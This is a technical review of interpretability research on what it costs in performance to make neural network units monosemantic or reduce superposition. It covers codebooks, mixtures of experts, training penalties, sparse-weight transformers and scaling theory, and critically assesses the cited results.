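An earlier design discards even more information. In *Codebook Features*, Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) added codebooks to trained language models after attention heads or MLP layers. Each codebook is a learned list of typically 10,000 vectors, called codes. The model replaces each activation vector with the sum of the *k* codes most similar to it. Each code is either on or off, so it can't carry a second meaning through weak activations. Eight codes from a list of 10,000 carry only 91 bits, while an ordinary vector of 1,024 16-bit numbers holds 16,384 bits.

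The researchers then continued training so the models could adapt. The main tests used a 410-million-parameter model and text from Wikipedia.

| Model after further training | Loss | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 410 million parameters | 2.41 | – |
| Ordinary, 160 million parameters | 2.72 | 0.31 |
| Codebooks on attention heads, 8 codes each | 2.74 | 0.33 |
| Codebooks on attention heads, 64 codes each | 2.55 | 0.14 |
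| Codebooks on MLP layers, 100 codes each | 3.03 | 0.62 |
| 16 small codebooks per MLP layer, 64 codes each | 2.57 | 0.16 |

With eight codes per attention head, the model performed about as well as one 60 per cent smaller. A single codebook per MLP layer hurt performance more, even with 100 codes. Splitting it into 16 smaller codebooks recovered most of the lost performance, but activated 1,024 codes per layer. This is hardly sparse, because the residual stream also has 1,024 dimensions. In a one-layer model trained on children's stories, however, an MLP codebook with 100 codes did not raise the loss.

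The codebooks add parameters and slow the model down. Based on the stated dimensions, codebooks for all the attention heads of the larger model contain about 246 million parameters, more than half as many as the model itself has. With codebooks, the model generated text at about half its normal speed using a fast search method and at less than a third without one.

A model can get much worse at its task even when its loss rises only slightly. Tamkin and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer on sequences from an artificial system with 100 states, in which each state can be followed by only ten others, so every step the model generates can be checked. With one active code per codebook, the loss rose from 1.179 to 1.269, but the share of valid steps in the sequences the model generated fell from 97 to 64 per cent. With 128 codes, the model was nearly as good as the original by both measures.

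The researchers studied the version with one code. Selected codes identified states with an average precision of 97 per cent, compared with 71 per cent for the best single neurons at the same recall. This model had the clearest codes, but it had become much worse at its task.

### Mixtures of experts

Mixture-of-experts models avoid the main inefficiency of the Sparse Transformer because they compute only the blocks of neurons, called experts, that a router selects for each token. *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (Yang et al., 2025) treats such a layer as one wide MLP in which most neurons are zero. Its model, MoE-X, also encourages sparse activations within each expert and favours experts in which few neurons fire.

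In one setup, Yang et al. used eight experts with 2,048 neurons each and activated two per token. The layer has 16,384 neurons but computes only 4,096 per token, the same number as the dense model in the comparison. It therefore has about four times as many MLP parameters as the dense model, with similar computation apart from the router. Yang et al. report lower perplexity than GPT-2 and better interpretability than a sparse autoencoder provides. One would expect the additional parameters to lower the loss anyway, so this result doesn't rule out a loss increase from the constraints on individual neurons.

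Experts can also be far smaller and more numerous. Some designs have 262,144 experts per layer, and their total number of parameters grows only with the square root of the number of experts. They save memory by building experts from shared parts, so the experts are not fully independent.

Ordinary mixtures of experts may have cleaner neurons even without training for interpretability. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) compared twelve models by training simple classifiers to detect a concept from the activations of only *k* neurons. In dense models, classifiers using one neuron often did poorly and improved with more neurons, whereas in mixtures of experts one neuron often worked nearly as well as many. The difference was greater in models that activated a smaller share of their experts.

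This is encouraging because developers already use mixtures of experts, which are sparse, to get better performance from the same computation. The main drawback is that these models need more memory. But the test covers only concepts that the researchers chose, so a neuron that detects one of them well could also respond to others outside the test. Korznikov and colleagues describe the active units of such models as still polysemantic. Both can be right if experts reduce the number of meanings per neuron, but not to one.

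The router may explain part of the improvement. If it sends computer code and poetry to different experts, a neuron in the code expert never has to respond to poetry. Two meanings that would share a neuron in a dense layer then belong to different neurons. Elhage and colleagues expected this kind of splitting to require little extra computation when a network computes only its active neurons. Features that often occur in the same text would benefit less from routing, because the router sends them to the same expert.

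### Splitting the units of a finished model

Researchers can also widen a layer after training. They usually train a sparse replacement that only approximates the original layer. According to *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice*, replacements with sparse neurons raise the loss significantly. The paper's method instead expands a trained layer into tens of thousands of specialised sublayers.

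In *DUNE*, Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026) avoid the approximation by splitting a layer's units into smaller ones that add up exactly to the originals. In the paper's first version, titled *Interpretability Without Tradeoffs* (May 2026), they promised interpretability "(almost) without a tradeoff".

Suppose a unit computes 3*q*₁ + 2*q*₂, where *q*₁ is active for dogs and *q*₂ for violins. Two subunits, 3*q*₁ and 2*q*₂, can replace it if their outputs are added. To find such splits, the method collects the inputs that activate a unit most strongly and records how much each neuron in the previous layer contributed. It groups inputs with similar patterns of contributions and creates a subunit for each group. A weight that matters mainly to some of the groups goes to their subunits, and all the subunits share the remaining weights equally.

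The main test used the last layer of DINOv2, an image model, with eight times as many subunits as original units. Classification accuracy stayed at 84.3 per cent, while sparse autoencoders and similar methods lost up to seven percentage points. The researchers also tested how well a single concept predicts a unit's activation across all images, including those that activate it weakly. The average correlation rose from 0.10 for the original units to 0.34 for the subunits, the best result of any method compared but still far from what one would expect of a monosemantic unit. Splitting the weights at random gave much worse results, so the improvement doesn't come just from having more units.

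Performance stays the same because no activation function comes between the subunits and their sum, so the rest of the network receives the same numbers as before. The units in these tests are the outputs of an MLP layer's second weight matrix, which go to the residual stream, not the neurons between the two matrices. Any features that interfere in the sum still interfere. The method therefore gives researchers a clearer description of a network that may still have a lot of superposition, and the unchanged accuracy is not evidence that the network could do without superposition.

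Splitting a single layer modestly increased running time and memory use. Processing a batch of 256 images took 436 milliseconds instead of 374 and used 577 megabytes of memory instead of 502. Finding the splits took 26 to 30 hours on one graphics processor, though Bağcı and colleagues had not optimised this step. Since both versions give identical outputs, people who only want to use the model can run the original and leave the larger version to researchers.

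The method also preserved the predictions of two small language models. In Google's Gemma 3 270M, three of the units examined split into 19 to 24 subunits each. Some sparse autoencoders did better than this method on the standard versions of several interpretability tests. The subunits are also active most of the time and can be negative, so a complete account of what the layer does on one input has to include nearly all of them.

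## What do training penalties for monosemantic neurons cost?

A training penalty doesn't change a network's architecture, so researchers can compare networks of the same size and attribute any difference in accuracy to the penalty. Most who tried such penalties, or similar changes to the training signal, reported little or no drop in performance, and several reported gains. But none showed that neurons throughout the network had stopped sharing features.

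A network trained with a monosemanticity penalty may keep its accuracy for several reasons. The task may leave the network with spare capacity, or the penalty may be too weak to change the neurons much. The penalty may also improve a proxy for monosemanticity while neurons still represent multiple features. Only the spare-capacity explanation would mean that making neurons monosemantic does little harm to accuracy.

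### Class selectivity in image classifiers

The most thorough experiment pushed in both directions. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, measured how strongly each unit of an image classifier favours one class of images. They averaged the unit's activation over all images of each class and calculated

SI = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the average for the unit's favourite class and μ_rest is the average for all the others. The index is 0 for a unit that responds equally to every class and 1 for a unit that responds to only one. The training loss was then

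L = classification loss − α · (mean SI)

so a positive α rewards selective units and a negative α discourages them. Earlier studies had mostly switched off single units in finished networks, which can't show whether a network needs to learn selective units in the first place.

Leavitt and Morcos trained 20 networks at each setting. ResNet18 networks were trained to sort small photographs from Tiny ImageNet into 200 classes, and the smaller ResNet20 networks were trained to sort those from CIFAR-10 into ten.

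| Network | α | Mean selectivity | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0 | 0.35 | 51.6% |
| ResNet18 | −1 | 0.22 | 53.6% |
| ResNet18 | −3 | 0.12 | No significant change |
| ResNet18 | +5 | Raised | About 25% |
| ResNet20 | 0 | 0.22 | Reference |
| ResNet20 | −1 | 0.07 | Slightly lower |
| ResNet20 | +0.7 | Raised | 5 points lower |

Lowering selectivity did little harm and sometimes helped. VGG16, a third network, lost only half a percentage point of accuracy when its selectivity fell to a fifth of the normal level. Raising selectivity reduced accuracy in all three networks, even at the smallest value tested, α = 0.1.

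Strong pressure towards selectivity left many of ResNet20's units dead, but this did not explain the losses, because accuracy still collapsed when the researchers used an activation function that kept every unit alive. Most units also remained active on most images, so they had not become selective just by rarely activating.

In the networks trained to be less selective, the penalty could have rotated selectivity away from the neurons' axes instead of reducing it, so Leavitt and Morcos also searched each layer for the rotation with the highest selectivity. This maximum fell as the penalty grew stronger, except in the last two convolutional layers, where it hardly changed.

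Class selectivity is not the same as monosemanticity, so these results don't establish that monosemantic neurons greatly reduce performance. A unit that detects fur and responds equally to 60 of the 200 classes is monosemantic, but its selectivity index is only 0.54. A unit that responds equally to cats and cars, and to nothing else, is polysemantic but scores 0.99. An edge detector that is useful for every class scores about 0.

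Rewarding selectivity therefore discourages general features such as edges and fur, but does almost nothing to stop cats and cars from sharing a neuron. The drop to 25 per cent probably reflects the value of general features more than the value of sharing neurons. Accuracy also fell when the researchers rewarded selectivity only in the first three layers, where general features matter most, and when they rewarded it only in the last three, where one might expect class-specific units to help.

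Spare capacity best explains why networks could be made less selective with little loss of accuracy, at least on CIFAR-10, where ResNet20 had learned over three times as much selectivity as it needed. The accuracy gain on Tiny ImageNet may have come from less overfitting, since that dataset has only 500 training images per class. Neither result shows that polysemantic neurons are useful.

### A rule that inhibits monosemantic neurons

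In language models, two groups drew opposite conclusions about whether monosemantic neurons help performance. Wang, Di and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from Emergence*, proposed that large models perform well partly because fewer of their neurons are monosemantic. They therefore tried to reduce the number further during training. To find candidates, they scored each neuron's activation *z* on an input by

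φ = (*z* − *z̄*)² / *S*²

where *z̄* and *S*² are the neuron's mean and variance over earlier inputs. A high score means that the neuron is far from its usual value.

The researchers then replaced the activation of the highest-scoring neuron with

*z*′ = −*z* + (*z̄* + *z*)

where training treats the bracket as a constant. If the mean is 1 and the activation is 7, the later layers receive −7 + 8 = 1, so they have to manage without the neuron's information. Training then tries to move this value back towards 7. To raise it from 1 to 2, the neuron's own activation has to fall from 7 to 6, because it enters with a minus sign. Without the reversed sign, the same step would have raised the activation to 8 and made the neuron respond even more strongly.

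Wang and colleagues applied the rule while fine-tuning BERT, an early Google language model, on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. The average score rose from 79.6 to 80.2, and to 80.5 after they tuned the strength of the rule and the number of neurons it affected. Nearly four fifths of the gain before tuning came from two of the nine scores, those for judging grammar and for recognising whether one sentence follows from another. Wang and colleagues took the 79.6 from the original BERT paper rather than running the baseline again.

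The results were similar for other models. Three sizes of Swin Transformer, an image classifier, gained between zero and 0.2 percentage points in accuracy. The error of a rainfall forecasting model barely changed with the standard rule, but fell by 0.5 or 3.8 per cent after tuning, depending on the error measure.

There is little sign that having fewer monosemantic neurons caused these gains. On the largest Swin model, one update with the rule reduced φ by an average of 0.013 per cent, compared with 0.003 per cent in ordinary training. Wang and colleagues attribute the small change to a low learning rate. The reductions could add up over many updates, but these per-update averages don't show how monosemantic the finished network was.

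The version without the reversed sign increased φ by 0.044 per cent per update, yet the largest Swin model reached 85.1 per cent accuracy with either version or with neither. On GLUE, the version that increased φ also scored 79.8, slightly above the published baseline. Both versions hide a neuron's activation from the later layers during training, much as dropout does, which may help regardless of what happens to monosemanticity.

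The score φ also measures how rarely a neuron is active, rather than whether it represents a single feature. Suppose a neuron has the value 1 on a fraction *p* of inputs and 0 on the rest. Its mean is *p* and its variance is *p*(1 − *p*), so φ is (1 − *p*)/*p* when the neuron is active. A neuron active on 1 per cent of inputs scores 99, whether those inputs are all French or half French and half chess notation. A monosemantic neuron for a feature present in half of all inputs scores only 1.

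### A penalty on similar activations

Yan, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?*, replied that monosemanticity should be encouraged. They studied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model to favour the better of two answers. DPO made the activation vectors of different inputs less similar, which the researchers took as a sign of greater monosemanticity. They then added the penalty

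‖*zz*ᵀ − *I*‖²

with a weight of 0.0001, where *z* holds the normalised activations and *I* is the identity matrix. The penalty is zero when the activations are completely uncorrelated.

The models were three versions of Llama, Meta's family of open language models. The table gives the percentage of answers that GPT-3.5 judged acceptable, first with DPO alone and then with the penalty.

| Model | Toxicity | Reframing negative thoughts | Sycophancy |
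|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 44.0 → 56.0 | 45.6 → 53.3 | 11.1 → 22.2 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 30.0 → 43.0 | 69.5 → 75.8 | 68.0 → 74.0 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 56.0 → 57.0 | 78.3 → 84.2 | 13.3 → 17.8 |

These gains are much larger than those of Wang and colleagues, but they measure success at preference training, not general capability. Yan and colleagues attribute the gains to less overfitting, a common problem when DPO has little data, but a penalty can reduce overfitting without making any neuron monosemantic.

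A more direct penalty on the size of activations, which favours having few active neurons, beat plain DPO on all three tests with the base Llama 2 model but did worse on all three with the chat version. If monosemanticity caused the gains, one would expect this penalty to help more consistently.

The similarity measure can't identify monosemantic neurons. It depends on the angles between activation vectors, and rotating all the vectors together leaves those angles unchanged. A layer of monosemantic neurons therefore gets the same score as a rotated version in which every neuron responds to a mix of features. Complete decorrelation would also be undesirable in a monosemantic layer, because two French texts should both activate the neuron for French.

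The researchers did report one change that depends on individual neurons, a higher variance across neurons in the deeper layers with the penalty. They interpret this as greater activation sparsity, but larger activations overall would also raise the variance.

### Do the two studies contradict each other?

Their measurements are compatible even though their recommendations conflict. Suppose a layer has 16 neurons and each of 16 equally common inputs activates a different neuron. All the activation vectors are at right angles, so the layer is perfectly decorrelated, and φ is 15 for each active neuron.

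A suitable rotation spreads every vector evenly over all 16 neurons. The vectors are still at right angles, so Yan and colleagues' measure doesn't change. But 15 of the neurons (the last is constant) are now positive on half of the inputs and negative on the other half, which lowers their φ to 1. By Wang and colleagues' measure, the layer has lost its monosemantic neurons.

A network could therefore become less monosemantic by one measure and stay just as monosemantic by the other, or improve on both. The studies also used different models, tasks and kinds of training. Wang and colleagues probably applied too little pressure to test their hypothesis, and Yan and colleagues changed a proxy that is compatible with any amount of mixing. Neither study shows how much performance a language model would lose or gain if its neurons were made monosemantic.

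### Overlap between words

More recent work claims better interpretability at no cost. Chang, Deng and Chen (2025), in *SAFR*, trained a one-layer transformer to tell positive from negative film reviews, using two datasets, SST-2 and IMDB. Their method adds a layer that learns which tokens are important, along with two penalties. One penalty discourages overlap between the representations of important tokens. It is based on

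*P*ᵢ = Σⱼ≠ᵢ (*ĥ*ᵢ·*h*ⱼ)²

where *h*ᵢ is the vector for token *i* and *ĥ*ᵢ is the same vector scaled to length one. The other penalty encourages overlap between tokens that attend strongly to each other.

| Model | SST-2 accuracy | IMDB accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 70.21% | 80.14% |
| With the extra layer, no penalties | 72.56% | 78.43% |
| With the extra layer and both penalties | 72.96% | 78.45% |

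The extra layer accounted for most of the accuracy gain on SST-2 and all of the accuracy loss on IMDB. The penalties themselves changed accuracy by 0.4 percentage points or less, but when Chang and colleagues raised both penalty weights from 0.1 to 100, accuracy on SST-2 fell to 63.01 per cent.

The quantity *P*ᵢ compares tokens in one text with one another and doesn't measure how many meanings a neuron has. Like Yan and colleagues' measure, it stays the same if all the vectors are rotated. To test interpretability, the researchers deleted the 30 per cent of tokens whose representations overlapped least with others, relative to their size, and measured how far accuracy fell. This test doesn't examine neurons' meanings either. Accuracy fell by 17 points on SST-2 and 28 on IMDB with the penalties, compared with about 4 on each for the ordinary model.

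This shows that the model's geometry had become a better guide to which words matter. The result is useful, but it supports only the conclusion that a proxy changed with little loss of performance. Heavier penalties didn't strengthen this effect, since the drop on SST-2 shrank to about 9 points at a weight of 100.

Overlap scores can also mislead when a word has several meanings. If a neuron fires for "bank" as both a lender and a riverside, its score suggests that it stores two unrelated concepts, although it may simply respond to the word. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, separated the two effects in models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters. The same word with different meanings consistently produced more overlap than different words with the same meaning. A penalty on overlap may therefore partly change how a network handles spelling.

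### Rewarding units for responding to similar images

A better proxy compares the inputs that activate a unit. Nasiri-Sarvi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *MonoLoss*, used a separate image model to calculate the similarity *s*ₙₘ of every pair of images. If a unit's activation on image *n*, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, is *a*ₙ, its score is

MS = Σ *a*ₙ*a*ₘ*s*ₙₘ / Σ *a*ₙ*a*ₘ

where both sums run over all pairs. The score is the average similarity of the images that activate the unit, with more weight on pairs that activate it strongly. The penalty is one minus the average score of all active units, multiplied by a coefficient λ.

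Unlike class selectivity, this score falls when a unit responds to both cats and cars. Suppose images of the same kind have a similarity of 0.9 and images of different kinds have a similarity of 0.5. A unit that responds equally to equal numbers of both scores about 0.7, compared with 0.9 for a pure cat unit. But if it responds to cars only a tenth as strongly as to cats, it scores 0.83, so a weak second meaning lowers the score only slightly.

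Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues fine-tuned two pretrained classifiers with this penalty. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

| λ | ResNet-50 | CLIP ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.34% | 78.45% |
| 0.03 | 80.29% | 78.50% |
| 0.05 | 80.25% | 78.34% |
| 0.07 | 80.31% | 78.50% |
| 0.10 | 80.93% | 78.52% |

With 50,000 test images, each accuracy figure has a standard error of about 0.18 percentage points. Only ResNet-50's gain at λ = 0.10 stands out from this noise, and the three weaker penalties left that model slightly below the baseline. The best gains on the smaller CIFAR datasets were between 0.1 and 0.4 points, which is also close to the noise. The evidence better supports a near-zero loss of accuracy than a consistent gain.

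However, the researchers made only a new layer monosemantic. When they applied the penalty directly to the pretrained network, it overfitted to a fixed set of images, so they added a linear layer just before the final classification and penalised only that. One unit in this layer was active on 73 images, compared with 2,837 for a unit of the same rank without the penalty. Neurons in the rest of the network could still share features, much as SoLU models could still have hidden features despite their tidy activations.

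The task is also easy because the new layer sits just before classification, where the network has to separate the classes anyway, and units that respond to similar images suit that purpose. Spare capacity may well explain the small loss in performance there, but we can infer little from this about earlier layers, which must represent many features at once.

The same researchers also applied the penalty to sparse autoencoders, where they tried a wider range of strengths. Stronger penalties generally raised the scores of the best features but left others with a score of zero. At the strongest setting for one image model, nearly 40 per cent of the features scored zero. A higher average among the remaining features can therefore come partly from the loss of the others.

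### Making neighbouring neurons similar

Topographic training arranges neurons on a grid and encourages neighbours to have similar weights, an idea borrowed from maps in the brain. Ranka, Pandere and D'souza (2026), in *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*, tested whether it also makes neurons easier to interpret. They added to the classification loss

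α Σ ‖*w*ᵢ − *w*ⱼ‖²

where the sum runs over neighbouring units and *w*ᵢ holds the weights of unit *i*. They trained a small vision transformer on 100 ImageNet classes, with three runs at each strength, and applied the penalty to the output weights of its attention layers.

| α | Accuracy | Neuron selectivity | Active autoencoder features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61.2% | 0.234 | 1,274 |
| 0.1 | 61.4% | 0.235 | 1,306 |
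| 1.0 | 59.6% | 0.236 | 1,134 |

Selectivity hardly changed. As measured here, it is 1 for a neuron that responds to a single class and 0 for one that responds equally to all classes. Because the measure is based on entropy over classes, it has the same weakness as Leavitt and Morcos's index. A neuron that responds equally to two unrelated classes scores 0.85, while a clean detector for a feature shared by 30 classes scores 0.26. The flat result therefore doesn't rule out changes in features that span several classes.

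The penalty gave a few units more influence over each prediction, but it did not make individual neurons more selective. Ranka and colleagues took the 16 units most active for a class and copied their activations from an image of that class into the network as it processed another image. In the ordinary network, this changed the output 1.7 times as much as copying the activations of 16 random units. With the strongest penalty, the ratio was 2.8.

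The researchers measured superposition by counting how many sparse autoencoder features were active on an average token. The count fell by 11 per cent at α = 1.0, which would suggest less superposition. But the reported counts are above 1,000, which contradicts the paper's description of an autoencoder that allows only 32 active features. With so many features active at once, the count is also a doubtful measure of how many features share the network's neurons.

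The fall in measured superposition came with a loss of 1.6 percentage points in accuracy. Across the nine networks, accuracy alone accounted for 72 per cent of the variation in the feature count, so the count may have fallen simply because the network learned less. The researchers did not compare networks of equal accuracy, which would have separated this explanation from a direct effect of the penalty. At α = 0.1, where the penalty did not reduce accuracy, measured superposition did not fall.

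## Does the cost grow or shrink as models get larger?

If the performance penalty for suppressing superposition changes greatly with model size, measurements from small networks are a poor guide to frontier models. The SoLU experiments gave an early hint that it might, because the penalty without LayerNorm was greater in larger models. A later theory predicts that networks whose features don't share dimensions fall further behind networks with superposition as model size increases. Experiments with sparse weights and with concept layers look more encouraging, but they measure the penalty differently and leave much of the superposition in place.

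### A theory of width and loss

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, started from Elhage and colleagues' storage model, in which a network compresses *n* features into *m* dimensions and then restores them. They made some features more common than others. The *i*th most common feature is present with a probability *p*ᵢ proportional to *i*^−α, so frequencies fall off more steeply when α is larger.

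The experiments used weight decay to vary the amount of superposition without changing the data. Strong decay shrinks the weights, and a rare feature does little to counteract this, so its direction vanishes. The network then represents only about *m* features, with almost no overlap. Reversing the decay pulls every feature's vector towards length one, however rare the feature is, so the network stores all the features in overlapping directions.

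Without sharing, the loss comes from the features that the network leaves out. Values in this experiment are uniform between 0 and 2, so each time an omitted feature occurs, the squared error is 4/3 on average:

*L* = (4/3) Σᵢ>ₘ *p*ᵢ

If α is above 1 and there are far more features than dimensions, this sum falls as *m*^−(α−1). The networks with the least superposition followed this rule well.

With strong sharing, every feature is represented, and the loss comes from interference. The squared error that one feature causes in another depends on their squared overlap. When features greatly outnumber the *m* dimensions, the Welch–Rankin bound implies that the squared overlap averages at least about 1/*m*. Training brought the most common features close to that limit, and the loss fell roughly as 1/*m*. Liu and colleagues tested three very different frequency distributions in networks with 10,240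 features and between 8 and 1,024 dimensions, and measured exponents of 0.89, 1.0 and 1.01. When α is above 1.5, the loss falls faster, roughly as *m*^−2(α−1), twice the exponent without sharing.

For α = 1.2, the two rules give very different returns on extra width:

| | No sharing | Strong sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Loss is proportional to | *m*^−0.2 | *m*^−1 |
| Doubling the width cuts the loss by | 13% | 50% |
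| Width needed to halve the loss | 32 times | 2 times |
| Width needed to cut the loss to a tenth | 100,000 times | 10 times |

The left-hand column assumes infinitely many features. If there are only 10,240, going from 100 to 200 dimensions cuts the loss by 21 per cent instead of 13, and a network with 10,240 dimensions omits none. The prediction that the disadvantage keeps growing therefore holds only if useful features far outnumber the dimensions of any network developers can feasibly build.

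Weight decay is also an imperfect control. When it was too strong, it erased features that would have fitted without overlap, so part of the loss in those networks did not come from the lack of sharing. Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by checking the rule on the networks nearest to the ideal case. They did not solve the model mathematically; they observed the exponent for strong sharing and explained it only in outline.

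### Do language models follow the theory?

To connect the toy model with real language models, Liu and colleagues treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature. The feature's direction is the token's row in the language-model head, the last matrix, which turns the residual stream into a score for every token. They examined four families of open models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia) with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. No token's row was close to zero, so the models represent all their tokens. They must do so in superposition, because they have more than 50,000 tokens but at most several thousand residual dimensions.

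The average squared overlap between rows fell roughly as 1/*m*, though the points were too scattered to fit with a line. This is weak evidence for the theory, because random directions also have an average squared overlap of 1/*m*.

The losses are more informative. The researchers fitted

*L* = *C*/*m*^*a* + constant

with the same *C* and *a* for all models and a separate constant for each of the 16 combinations of model family and test dataset. They found *a* = 0.91 ± 0.04. Converting the Chinchilla results from parameters to width gave 0.88 ± 0.06. Both are close to the 1 that the theory predicts for strong sharing.

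But other mechanisms could produce a similar exponent. Liu and colleagues cite a model in which a wider network averages more noisy copies of the same computation, which also makes the loss fall as 1/*m*. They think this model applies mainly to networks with more capacity than they need. Wider language models are usually deeper as well, so a fit against width also includes the benefit of depth. The theory covers only the loss from representing tokens. Liu and colleagues left the loss from processing tokens in the transformer layers for later work, and they expect it to matter more above 70 billion parameters, where developers have mostly added depth.

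The decisive comparison in the toy model was between networks with and without superposition at several widths, and nobody has repeated it with language models. The theory also doesn't explain why language models trained with weight decay have so much superposition, even though ordinary weight decay suppresses it in the toy model.

The evidence also concerns the residual stream, while most attempts to make neurons monosemantic, including the Sparse Transformer, don't reduce superposition there. If Liu and colleagues are right, removing superposition from the residual stream would greatly reduce performance, especially in larger models. Their theory applies to MLP neurons only by analogy. An MLP layer of fixed width with one feature per neuron would also have to drop its least useful features, but developers can widen the layer without widening the stream.

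### Sparse weights in larger models

Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, tested size directly by widening their weight-sparse transformers while keeping the number of layers the same. They judged interpretability by the size of the circuits, the parts of a network that it needs for a task, on 20 simple Python tasks. What happened depended on what they held constant:

- With a fixed total number of weights, setting more of them to zero made the circuits smaller but raised the loss.
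- With a fixed number of nonzero weights, a wider model had both a lower loss and smaller circuits.

Larger models therefore offered a better trade-off between capability and interpretability. One reason is that a nonzero weight's position carries information, as does its value. Specifying the positions takes about 5 bits per nonzero weight if one weight in ten is nonzero, and about 11 if only one in a thousand is, so the same number of connections can describe a more elaborate network when the weights are sparser.

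Training on more tokens lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger, so the favourable trend applies to width but not to training data.

The improvement also starts from a large gap, since sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of comparable capability. Gao and colleagues had not scaled the models past tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable. They hope eventually to build and study such models up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model.

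### Where the extra compute goes

Much of that cost comes from hardware. Graphics processors are fastest at multiplying dense blocks of numbers. On Nvidia's H100, the units built for this perform about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. Scattered nonzero weights don't form dense blocks, so the usual software multiplies the whole matrix, including the zeros. If one weight in a thousand is nonzero, 999 of every 1,000 multiplications are wasted.

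This waste alone is as large as the highest figure for the total increase in compute. The sparsest models might need no more multiplications by nonzero weights than comparable dense models do. The estimate is rough, because many of the models were less sparse and Gao and colleagues don't divide the total into its causes. But it shows that a model could need 1,000 times the compute even if the penalty for having less superposition were very small.

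Better software could recover part of the waste. Gao and colleagues found that skipping the zeros on the slower units saves time once fewer than about 1 per cent of the weights are nonzero. If the time then falls in proportion to the number of nonzero weights, the computation is about ten times faster when one weight in a thousand is nonzero. They argue that even specialised chips could not close the gap completely, because the wiring that connects any weight to any arithmetic unit takes up space that a dense design can use for computation.

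Training adds further costs:

- To decide which weights to keep, the method computes gradients for all of them, including those that are currently zero.
- The optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights, stores running averages for every weight, and discarding most of these averages made training worse.
- Each model starts out dense and loses its weights gradually over the first half of training, or the first 80 per cent in the largest and sparsest models.
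- Many neurons die during training and contribute nothing.

None of these is a cost of monosemanticity as such, and a better training method could reduce them all.

Nobody has measured the remaining share, which is due to less superposition. One could estimate it by comparing a sparse and a dense model trained on the same text, where the dense model has as many weights as the sparse one has nonzero weights. This share may be small, since spreading the same number of nonzero weights over a wider network lowered the loss. If so, reducing superposition mainly requires a wider network, much as in the Sparse Transformer.

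The sparse models still contained some superposition, though much less than dense models. Gao and colleagues found concepts spread over several neurons that also had other functions, especially on harder tasks. They suggest that the models may be too narrow, with thousands of units where large sparse autoencoders have millions, or that a little superposition within small groups of neurons may be fundamentally advantageous. In the second case, removing the remaining superposition would raise the loss by an amount that these experiments don't measure.

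### A layer of named concepts

The most optimistic claim about scale comes from Guide Labs, which develops interpretable language models. Its August 2026 paper, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues), reports that building interpretability into training causes a "small, fixed scaling offset" rather than a growing penalty. The company has an obvious interest in that conclusion because it built both the method and the model, Steerling-8B.

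The method inserts a layer between the last transformer layer and the language-model head. If *h* is the vector that the transformer produces for a token, the new layer rewrites it as

*h̄* = *k̂* + *û* + ε

The first part, *k̂*, is a weighted sum of vectors for more than 33,000 named concepts. An automated process produced the names and also labelled over a trillion tokens of training text. The second part, *û*, is a similar sum over about 100,000 unnamed concepts, which the model learns for itself. The residual, ε = *h* − *k̂* − *û*, is what remains. Because the language-model head is linear, the score of each possible token is exactly the sum of the contributions from individual concepts and from ε.

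Several extra training terms give the layer its meaning. One rewards the model for detecting the named concepts present in a passage. Another trains the unnamed concepts to reproduce what the named ones don't capture, and a third penalizes overlap in the information the two groups carry. Training also randomly drops the residual, ε, and often replaces the model's predictions of named concepts with the correct labels, so the model can't rely on the residual alone.

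These interventions matter because the equation alone doesn't restrict the model. Adding ε to *k̂* + *û* gives *h* again, so when nothing is dropped or replaced, as in ordinary use, the language-model head receives the same vector as it would without the layer. Any loss of capability must therefore come from the training pressure. As in SoLU with LayerNorm, suppressed information can still reach the output by another route.

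### Is the offset small and fixed?

To measure the cost, Madsen and colleagues trained two kinds of language model with and without the concept layer. Autoregressive models predict the next token, and the diffusion models used here fill in masked tokens one block at a time. At each of four compute levels, the researchers trained four to six model sizes, giving smaller models more text to keep total compute about the same. They estimated the best loss at each level and fitted a power law to the four estimates. They also fitted a Chinchilla-style formula to all the runs to estimate the loss floor.

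| Model | Exponent of loss against compute | Estimated floor, with 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | −0.060 | 1.86 (1.52 to 1.93) |
| Autoregressive with concepts | −0.070 | 1.19 (0.49 to 1.59) |
| Diffusion | −0.053 | 2.66 (1.95 to 2.84) |
| Diffusion with concepts | −0.072 | 1.94 (0.14 to 2.47) |

The claimed offset is a difference between exponents, so the gap in loss changes with scale. Taken literally, the autoregressive figures mean that a thousandfold increase in compute lowers the concept model's loss by about 7 per cent relative to the ordinary model's, so the concept model would eventually have the lower loss. Madsen and colleagues don't draw that conclusion. They attribute the steeper slope to the smallest concept models, whose concept layer is far too large for them.

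The figures support this explanation. The layer makes up 89 per cent of all parameters in the smallest model, whose transformer has 9.2 million parameters. That share falls to 55 per cent with a transformer of 86.5 million parameters, 38 per cent at 198 million and 4 per cent in Steerling-8B. The number of concepts stays the same, so the layer grows only with the width of the residual stream, while the transformer grows with the square of the width and with depth.

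Part of the cost therefore shrinks by design. This helps anyone who wants a fixed list of concepts, but it doesn't show that the cost of a complete account of a model falls as the model grows. Larger models probably represent more features, and the cost of a list that grew with them would not become negligible so quickly.

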